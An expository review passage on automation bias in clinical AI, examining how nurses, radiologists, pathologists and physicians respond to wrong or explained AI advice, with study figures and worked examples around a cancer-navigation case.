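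The researchers adjusted for clinical experience, but nearly all of the variation in experience was among students. AI Frontiers also claims that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from the software's mistakes. That may be right, but the claim would need support from other studies. An experienced navigator might have a firmer opinion to weigh against the score, but she might also be quicker to think of a reason why the score makes sense.

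Experience with a particular tool could matter as much as nursing experience. Nurses learn to ignore a tool's alerts after months of false alarms, but the participants used this software for only ten cases.

### Nurses who intend to override

The best recent evidence on resistance comes from Romania. For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara between January and March 2025. The hospital was partway through introducing AI tools, including colour-coded scores for patients' risk of deterioration, task lists ordered by urgency, and suggested text for notes. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on any of these tools. The sample left out nurses who worked only with outpatients, which would exclude most cancer navigators.

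The study classed 26.8% of the nurses as over-trusting, 41.0% as having balanced trust and 32.2% as resisting AI. These figures are less informative than they look, because the researchers grouped the nurses by six measures of work and wellbeing rather than by trust. The measures were alert fatigue, mental workload, sleep problems, resilience, moral distress (knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it) and psychological safety (feeling able to speak up in the team). The researchers then compared the three groups' attitudes to AI and named the groups accordingly.

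The "over-trusting" nurses are therefore the 64 who were least strained at work. They had the lowest intention to override alerts, but nothing in the survey shows that they trusted the software more than it deserved. They also scored highest on a scale of attitudes to accepting or questioning AI advice, and elsewhere in the paper a high score on that scale counts as balanced trust. The survey doesn't show that a quarter of nurses follow alerts blindly.

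Nurses with high alert fatigue were more inclined to resist the software's advice. Nurses rated how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the advice in eight written scenarios, for a total between 8 and 40. The average was 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high alert fatigue. The second score is twice the first but still below the scale's midpoint of 24, so even the high-fatigue group did not, on average, say they would probably override the advice.

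The link between alert fatigue and overriding alerts may come partly from overlap in the questions. One item on the alert-fatigue scale is about whether nurses dismiss alerts without fully reading them, which is close to asking whether they override alerts. A nurse who answers yes will tend to score high on both. The causation could also be reversed, if nurses who already distrust AI find its alerts more tiresome. All the answers came from one questionnaire given at one time, so the data can't show which came first.

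After the researchers adjusted for other factors, nurses who scored five points higher on the fatigue scale, which runs from 12 to 60, scored an average of 1.6 points higher on override intention. All the measured factors together explained about a third of the variation in override intention. Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between fatigue and override intention, and that part of the link was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up.

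The moral-distress scale included a question about feeling pressured to follow a system's recommendation against one's own judgement. Nurses who scored high on the scale also tended to say they would override the system more often. These answers are compatible, since a nurse may follow an alert she thinks is wrong because her ward expects it, resent having to, and dismiss the next one when nobody will ask why.

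The larger problem is that the scale, like an override rate, does not separate correct alerts from incorrect ones. In one scenario, the software scores a stable patient as high risk, and nurses say whether they would dismiss the alert and carry on. For many such patients, dismissing it would be correct. The hospital had no logs that the researchers could link to the answers, so nobody knows how often these nurses overrode alerts in practice, or how often they were right to.

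### Doubt and action on hospital wards

Clinicians who doubt alerts in general may still act on them. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* (Chen, 2016) summarises a 2015 study of an automated sepsis warning system at an academic medical centre. The clinicians didn't think the system was beneficial, but its warnings still led to clinical action. The system predates today's prediction models, but the finding is a reason not to read the Timișoara nurses' answers as a forecast of what they will do.

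Nurses often have good grounds for doubt. *Detecting sepsis* describes an older hospital screen based on simple signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate. About a third of all screens were positive, and in almost two-thirds of those, neither the nurse nor the prescriber thought that infection was the cause. The nurses and prescribers may have been wrong about some of these, but if they had deferred to the screen every time, many patients would probably have been tested or treated for an infection they didn't have.

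In the same study, nurses suspected infection earlier than other clinicians did in patients who later moved to intensive care. The authors suggest this may be because bedside nurses spend more time with patients and notice small changes before the measurements shift. A hospital could lose this advantage if nurses rely on an alert, or the lack of one, instead of their own suspicion. A navigator, who is rarely at the bedside, has less of this advantage.

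### How one nurse can do both

In the editorial *Deciding with the machine*, Limongi (2026) describes two scenes that he expects to be familiar in any Latin American hospital. In one, a nurse gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable, and after weeks of false alerts she dismisses it by reflex. In the other, an inexperienced nurse delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. Limongi considers these two forms of the same problem, but the scenes are illustrations rather than data.

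He gives the two mistakes to two different people, but one nurse could easily make both. It depends partly on how accurate the alerts are and how much trouble it takes to check them. Suppose that acting on a false alert costs 10 units of time and harm, missing a patient costs 40, and checking an alert costs 5 and always gives the right answer. The expected costs for each alert are then:

| Share of alerts that are right | Act without checking | Dismiss without checking | Check first | Cheapest choice |
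|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 2 | 5 | Dismiss |
| 26% | 7.4 | 10.4 | 5 | Check |
| 90% | 1 | 36 | 5 | Act |

The same nurse, with the same priorities, would dismiss alerts from a poor tool, check those from a mediocre one and act at once on those from a good one, without being careless or biased. But she would miss the few patients whom the poor tool correctly flags, and she would make a commission error whenever an alert from the good tool is wrong.

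**Alert volume** increases the burden of each check, because checking takes time from other patients. At six minutes each, Ruth's flag and the ten others in the queue take just over an hour, and 40 flags would take four hours. In the example, once the burden of a check reaches 8 units, checking is never better than both dismissing the alert and acting on it unchecked. The nurse then does best to dismiss alerts from any tool that is right less than 20% of the time and to act unchecked on alerts from more accurate tools. With the 26% tool, a nurse who would otherwise check the flags carefully would follow all of them unchecked when busy.

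Another nurse, who rates the harm of missing a patient at only 20, would do best to dismiss the 26% tool's alerts when she has no time to check them. This is one reason a rise in workload could lead nurses to defer to more alerts on one ward and dismiss more on another.

**Past accuracy** matters because nurses seldom know a tool's actual positive predictive value and have to judge from experience. With the children's intensive-care model, which has a positive predictive value of 4%, there is about a 44% chance that 20 alerts in a row will all be false. With a tool whose value is 26%, the chance is about 1 in 400. A nurse who sees 20 false alerts in a row might reasonably decide that the tool never works. But a navigator often can't tell which of her flags were false, so her opinion of the software may depend more on a few memorable cases or on what colleagues think of it.

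How easily nurses can check an alert depends on their job and on what the alert contains. A navigator without access to the electronic chart may only be able to check by telephone. A navigator with access can compare "albumin is low" with a laboratory result, but cannot verify a 24% risk for a single patient.

Urgency also affects whether it makes sense to act on a doubtful alert. *To Catch a Killer* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2021), a working paper on sepsis alerts that take caregivers' compliance into account, reports that mortality increases by up to 8% for every hour that proper treatment is delayed. Acting on a doubtful sepsis alert can therefore be sensible, but an oncology flag about risk over the next 60 days rarely justifies the same haste.

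The table is calculated as if a check always gives the right answer, but the Ohio State results call that into question. If the alert has already influenced how the nurse reads the chart, she will miss some of its errors. Suppose her check catches only half of the false alerts. With the 26% tool, the loss is then 8.7 units if she checks and 7.4 if she acts without checking, so the review isn't worth the time it takes.

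A nurse who habitually dismisses alerts can still make omission errors. Even a dismissed alert shows her the patient's name, but a patient with no flag may never come to her attention. She may distrust the software's warnings and still feel reassured when it gives none. With the Huntsman model, that reassurance would have almost no basis, because unflagged encounters were followed by an emergency visit nearly as often as encounters in general.

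### When a physician acts on the nurse's response

In many hospitals nurses can't order treatment, so their response to an alert matters partly because it affects what the physician does. In *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with the care process. Compliance doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because a physician who carries out every step for a patient without sepsis has also complied.

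A nurse's response can make a false alert look better supported than it is. Suppose that 25 of 100 alerts are correct. A nurse who assesses each patient herself might pass on 20 of the 25 correct alerts and 15 of the 75 false ones, so 57% of the alerts that reach the physician are correct. A nurse who defers to the software passes on all 100, of which only 25% are correct, and her agreement adds no second opinion to the software's. If the physician assumes that she has assessed the patients, he will think the alerts she passes on are more than twice as likely to be correct as they are.

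A nurse who dismisses a correct alert by reflex can also mislead the physician, who may never hear of the alert, or may hear that the nurse wasn't worried and take that as a clinical assessment.

Ruth's navigator wrote only "high risk of emergency visit, referred", which creates the same difficulty for the urgent clinic. If the navigator added that she had seen no new symptoms and was referring Ruth because of the score, the clinician there could weigh the referral properly.

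This effect is hard to measure from hospital records alone. Nurses probably respond faster to patients who look ill, and physicians treat such patients faster whatever the nurse does, so the two responses would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. Random assignment avoids this problem. SEPTIC, a trial at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospitals listed on Syfrah, compares no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescriber and alerts to both, so it can isolate what alerting the nurse adds. To learn about deference as well, the researchers would need to analyse correct and false alerts separately, because faster treatment overall could include faster treatment of patients who never had sepsis.

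Tests in live nursing work are also scarce for newer kinds of software. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed systems that can carry out a series of tasks with some independence. Of the thirteen reports that met the review's criteria, only two evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

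## How physicians and other clinicians respond to incorrect advice

Researchers have given wrong advice to physicians far more often than to nurses, usually while the physicians were looking at an image. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of these, 88 dealt with diagnostic interpretation and only 20 with screening or triage, the closest category to a navigator's queue. The experiments below are therefore good evidence that trained clinicians can follow wrong advice, but weaker evidence of how often a navigator would.

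### Early studies of decision support

In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research from several fields, focusing on health care. Most studies reported that clinicians performed better overall with decision-support software, but the reviewers warned that researchers often overlooked the new errors it could introduce. They proposed counting those errors by looking for "negative consultations", their term for cases where wrong advice reverses a correct opinion.

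*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians accepted negative consultations at rates of 6% to 11% in the studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed. Goddard and colleagues also named factors that might make clinicians more susceptible, including inexperience, overconfidence, mental workload, trust in the system and screen design.

A pooled estimate from the early research looks much larger. Wrong advice appeared to raise the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%, according to Rosbach and colleagues, who attribute the figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. If this is a relative increase, clinicians who would make 20 errors in 100 cases unaided would make about 25 with wrong advice. The advice would turn about 5 of their 80 correct judgements (6%) into errors, so the two estimates could describe much the same behaviour.

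*Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants they didn't need. If both figures refer to the same set of cases, more than half of the accepted errors did not lead to these prescriptions, perhaps because someone noticed the mistake in time.

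### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger effect. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists thought was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

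| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the software's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital whose software was nearly always right could therefore conclude that its junior radiologists were as good as its senior ones, and discover the difference only when the software gave incorrect advice.

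The differences in the table combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of these mammograms correctly on their own, about 15 of the 60 points would be help from correct advice and 45 would be harm from wrong advice. A wrong category also doesn't always change the patient's care, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

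*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice when unsure.

A 2026 eye-tracking study described in the same review examined omission errors in mammogram reading. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the 32-point drop is a poor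 estimate of the loss in ordinary screening. But the change in where readers looked suggests that a missing prompt affected how they searched the images, before they had a finding to accept or reject.

### Smaller figures from pathology

The 2026 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues produced a rate of only 7%. Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. At least two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with predictions from a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

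An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, participants switched from their first answer to the software's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or 7% of all assisted assessments.

The 560 assessments include those in which the software was right and so could not have misled anyone. The rate would be higher if it counted only correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice. If there had been 100 of those, for example, 38 reversals would be 38%. The mammography figures for wrong advice exclude cases where the software was right, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies.

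The software may not have caused all 38 reversals. A pathologist who estimates 27% could easily estimate 23% two weeks later, and no comparison group made the second estimate without AI.

With the software, the average error in participants' estimates fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had to hurry. But more of the switches across the 25% line were wrong than right. A clinic that acts on a threshold could likewise get better estimates overall but make worse decisions about patients near the cut-off.

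Participants did not have to adopt the software's answer outright to end up on the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × software's prediction

In their fitted model, the software's prediction had a weight (*w*) of 0.44 and the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 20% and the software predicts 40%. Her final estimate would be about 29%, which is above the threshold even though she moved less than halfway towards the software's prediction. The software's weight is close to the weight of 0.5 that the hypothetical nurse in the Ohio State example gave to misleading predictions. Participants relied less on poor predictions than on good ones, but the poor ones still influenced them.

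### Matching a wrong prediction without being misled

Agreeing with an AI prediction, even a wrong one, does not prove that a clinician deferred to it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The pathologists were right in 83.2% of readings without AI and 91.7% with it, a net gain of about 447 correct diagnoses over 5,264 pairs of readings. That gain could consist of 500 wrong diagnoses that became right with AI and 53 right ones that became wrong, or of 800 and 353, which would have very different implications for automation bias.

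Counting how often a pathologist's final diagnosis matches a wrong prediction can greatly overstate the software's influence. The pathologist and the software are looking at the same slide, so features that mislead one may mislead the other, and these pathologists were wrong about one time in six without any help. One of the trial's tasks, deciding whether tissue was benign or malignant, had only one wrong answer for each case, so when the software was wrong, every pathologist who was also wrong matched it.

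In a hypothetical set of 100 readings, the software is always wrong and the pathologists' final diagnosis matches it in 80. If they had already made the same mistake unaided in 65 of those 80, the software reversed 15 correct diagnoses. They started with 35 correct diagnoses, so the wrong advice misled them in 15 of 35 cases, or 43%. The 80% match rate overstates this effect because it includes the 65 mistakes they made unaided, and dividing the 15 reversals by all 100 readings understates it.

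The 65 shared mistakes may still do harm. A pathologist who was unsure of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking once the software gives the same one. In the trial, AI assistance raised confidence by 9% and agreement between pathologists from 0.55 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy also rose, so much of the added agreement was presumably on right answers. But a second pathologist who has seen the same prediction is a less independent check on the first.

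### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

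Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and 73.3% in the group given advice that included errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

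These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the flawed set had correct advice. If physicians did as well on those three as the error-free group did overall, they got only about 62% of the other three right, nearly 29 points below the error-free group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include some physicians who never saw the errors.

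The trial shows that a 20-hour course was not enough to protect these physicians. It doesn't show that training is useless because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken the course. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

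Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, although the model alone scored 92%. These results may differ from Qazi's because Qazi's physicians could read ready-made recommendations, while those in the earlier trial had to question the model themselves. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. A risk alert is more like a ready-made recommendation, since the nurse receives it without asking.

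### Experience, confidence and working conditions

Experience in the task seems to reduce the effect of wrong advice, but experts remain susceptible. In the mammography experiment, the gap between right and wrong advice was 23 points smaller for very experienced radiologists than for inexperienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.06 with each of three steps up in experience, or by 0.18 between people with under five years and those with over 15, but only two participants were in the least experienced group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

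Experience with the software may have the opposite effect. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, drawing on Goddard and colleagues, notes that familiarity with a technology can lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts and accept inaccurate information. This could help explain why findings on experience conflict, since a senior clinician may be experienced with both the task and the software. Years in oncology nursing may also protect a navigator less than years of reading mammograms protect a radiologist. The navigator may know a great deal about chemotherapy side effects but have had little practice predicting emergency visits and finding out whether she was right.

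**Confidence** can accompany either less or more reliance on software, depending on when researchers measure it. Pathology participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the software slightly less, while those who were more confident after seeing its prediction had relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when the software was present. Confidence may have made participants more willing to accept the prediction, but it seems at least as likely that they felt surer because the software's answer was close to theirs. A navigator's confidence after reading a flag is therefore a poor guide to whether she has checked it properly.

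Time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred in the pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants only ten seconds for half of the images. Participants reversed correct answers in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The reversed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few reversals and a wide spread of errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

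There is better evidence that hurried participants relied more on the software in general. The weight they gave its prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, and a separate measure of reliance also rose by a statistically significant amount. Giving the software more weight makes a bad prediction more damaging, even if it doesn't turn many more correct answers into wrong ones. But a ten-second countdown is a crude imitation of clinical pressure, as the researchers acknowledge, because busy clinicians usually have too many cases rather than a timer on each one.

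**Workload** differs from time pressure because a clinician can have several tasks without a deadline for any of them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. Participants in the image-reading experiments above mostly had no other tasks.

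**Task difficulty** includes both how hard the case is and how hard the advice is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. Advice can be hard to resist even when the case is easy to judge unaided, as in the Ohio State exercise. Difficulty can also make correct advice more valuable, so a hospital should expect its software to be most useful and most dangerous on many of the same cases.

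### What changes when the advice is a forecast

A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the mammogram again, and a biopsy can often settle whether cancer is present. Ruth Hallam's navigator has no comparable way to check a 24% risk of a visit that hasn't happened yet. If people defer more when advice is harder to check, that is a reason to expect navigators to defer more than radiologists.

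The closest evidence comes from a 2022 study, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, in which general practitioners estimated patients' cancer risk with AI assistance. On average, they gave the software's advice a weight of about 0.54. With that weight, a navigator who thought Ruth's risk was 10% and then saw 24% would move to about 18%. This might be sensible, since averaging two estimates often improves on either if they are reasonably independent. These two aren't, because the navigator relied on much of the same chart as the model. If the screen shows only a flag, she has no number to average and may simply accept or reject it.

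A wrong forecast is also harder to identify. Dratsch and colleagues knew which of their suggestions were incorrect, but a 24% risk can be accurate whether or not Ruth has an emergency visit. The navigator can still err by treating 24% as likely, or by failing to discount a score that is too high because of the cut hand. An experiment on navigators would have to test for both mistakes, and neither could be detected from whether a single patient later had an emergency visit.

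The radiologists also saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Most of a navigator's flags may be false from the start, which could make her more sceptical than the radiologists were. The eye-tracking results are more worrying for patients without a flag, because readers missed more cancers when the prompt was absent, even though they had to examine every case and a navigator does not.

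A navigator's main advantage is that she can phone the patient and learn something new, whereas looking at a mammogram for longer adds no information to the image. But the call helps only if she asks questions whose answers depend on whether the flag is right. Asking about tiredness would help little, because many people five weeks into chemotherapy would say they feel tired either way.

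## How explanation text changes deference

The explanation text beside Ruth Hallam's flag could lead her navigator to the note about the cut hand, or it could give the navigator reasons to stop looking. The effect depends partly on what the text contains, and designers use "explanation" to mean several different things.

### What the text can contain

| Part of the text | Example for Ruth | What the navigator can check |
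|---|---|---|
| **Contributing factors**, the inputs that raised the score | "Low albumin, weight loss, recent emergency visit" | Whether each one is in the chart, but not how much it matters for Ruth |
| **Source data**, the values behind those factors and their dates | "Albumin 3.1 g/dL, blood test nine days ago" | Whether the value is right and still current |
| **Statement of uncertainty** | "26 of 100 flagged patients had an emergency visit" | Nothing about Ruth, though the clinic can compare the figure with its own records |
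| **Instruction** | "Refer to the urgent clinic" | Whether a referral suits Ruth, which takes a full assessment |

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* asked cardiovascular staff about three ways of showing contributing factors in a prototype early-warning tool for chronic heart failure. SHAP values show how far each input moved the score. Counterfactuals show what would have to be different for the result to change, and anchors are short rules that are enough to produce the prediction. The staff liked SHAP best but thought no single form met their needs and wanted a combination.

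### Do reasons expose errors or hide them?

People who ask for explanations usually expect them to help the reader catch mistakes. For example, if an explanation shows that the albumin result dates from before Ruth's treatment, a navigator can discount it. The opposing hypothesis is that explanations make any output more persuasive because they give readers a justification they were looking for.

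These hypotheses predict different results. If explanations help clinicians spot errors, clinicians who see explanations should follow less of the wrong advice and at least as much of the right advice. If explanations merely persuade, clinicians should follow more of both. Explanations could also do both, exposing the error when the reasons for a wrong flag look wrong and persuading clinicians when they don't.

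An explanation can save the navigator work only if she can use it to check the software's answer faster than she could work out her own. Suppose a full chart review takes six minutes. If the text leads her to one note that takes a minute to read and shows whether the flag is correct, she saves five minutes. If she has to read the whole chart to judge the reasons, she might as well ignore them and assess Ruth herself.

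As with questions on the phone, a cheap check helps only if its result could count against the flag. Confirming that Ruth's albumin is low takes seconds, but it would be just as low if the flag were false. The emergency note is more informative, and the software can calculate how much depends on it. In a logistic regression, each input adds a fixed amount to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Suppose the recent visit added 0.5:

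log-odds with the visit: ln(0.24 ÷ 0.76) = −1.15

log-odds without it: −1.15 − 0.5 = −1.65, a probability of about 16%

Without the cut hand, Ruth would have fallen below the 20% threshold and would not have been flagged. This recalculation is rough because the model learned that weight from visits of every kind, but it shows the navigator that a single note could determine whether she is flagged.

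For most false flags, the listed factors are probably true. Many of the patients presumably did have low albumin or recent weight loss and stayed out of the emergency department anyway. A list of factors can't expose that kind of error. Explanations can help nurses spot stale, mistaken or irrelevant data, but they can't remove the uncertainty of a forecast.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

The best-known experiment on this question used pictures rather than text as explanations. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospitalists (physicians who care for inpatients), nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was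 to be the cause.

Each participant was due to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps, which are coloured overlays that mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it changed with each kind of help.

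| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of accuracy, which is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. That is a little too strong, because the interval runs from a small further loss to a recovery of nearly two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

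Even a small recovery could matter to a hospital. If the figures in the table were exact, then without heatmaps the AI would do more good than harm only if more than about 80% of cases got the standard model's predictions. With heatmaps, that threshold would fall to 67%. The estimates are too imprecise to plan around, but a larger experiment would be worth running.

More troubling, some of the flaws were obvious. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

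A heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not why that area mattered, so the reader has to guess. Text may be easier to check, because a sentence like "age over 80 raised this estimate" would state the problem directly. But a hurried clinician might also take that sentence as a sensible reason to suspect pneumonia in an old patient. The experiment can't show which would happen, and its main results don't separate nurse practitioners, the group closest to navigators, from the other two professions.

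### Written reasons for a prescription

An earlier experiment did test written reasons. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The researchers made up the software's recommendations, and one in three was wrong. Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had a "placebo" explanation, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A third group listed four features of the patient's history, and a fourth gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

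Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. Without a recommendation, the clinicians' average score was 0.357.

| Explanation | Score with right recommendation | Score with wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient's features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the recommendation was wrong, decisions were worst with the list of features, the version closest to the text on Ruth's alert. It was also the only version that scored significantly below the unaided score. The differences between the four versions were small enough to be chance, so this doesn't show that the list was worse than no explanation. Prescribing rules had the best score with wrong advice, as expected from the argument about checking, since a psychiatrist can compare a rule directly with the patient, but that difference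 could also be chance.

The data from Jacobs and colleagues may also be unreliable. They recruited through social media over two days, with a $20 gift card for each participant, and the psychiatrists' unaided scores were surprisingly low. Participants who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, while picking at random from the 24 drugs the experts rated would give about 4%. These participants may have deliberately avoided the software's choice, but some may not have been reading carefully.

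Explanations did not appear to make AI dosing advice more influential among intensive-care doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 of these doctors to set doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, as reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Doctors who saw an AI suggestion set fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those set by doctors who saw no advice. When the suggestion came with a list of the most important inputs, the difference was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with and without the list.

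This experiment had no agreed correct dose, so it measured only influence and can't show whether the list helped doctors reject bad suggestions. The suggestion alone may have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go. Some also commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense, and reasons that doctors find implausible are unlikely to persuade them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a later simulation, found that physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. This confirms that such advice influences physicians but doesn't isolate the effect of explaining it.

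The doctors' opinions of the explanations, like trust in general, did not predict their behaviour. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians were as confident after wrong recommendations as after right ones.

### Explanations written by language models

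Language models can turn a list of factors into fluent paragraphs, which clinicians tend to approve of. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that such reports on heart rhythms increased their trust in the prediction. The study collected ratings, not decisions, so the increased trust could be good or bad.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the explanation text itself in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

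Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI and by 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't show this. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis.

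Part of the gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its answers, raising its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. But when the researchers compared only cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant effect of the reasoning. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the model made the most difference.

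The ranked list was much worse when the model's advice was wrong. With it, radiologists gave the model's top diagnosis 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others. A list of three risk factors might similarly make a navigator less likely to look for facts that lower Ruth's risk, though nobody appears to have tested this.

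These percentages need caution because they rest on few errors. With 20 cases, 80% accuracy means only four wrong diagnoses, and the ranked list had seven wrong top answers. The groups therefore responded to different sets of errors, and some radiologists might have made the same mistakes unaided. Still, one pattern suggests that radiologists with the step-by-step format paid limited attention to the quality of the reasoning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they agreed with it in 90.8% of cases if the explanation was sound and 94.0% if it was flawed.

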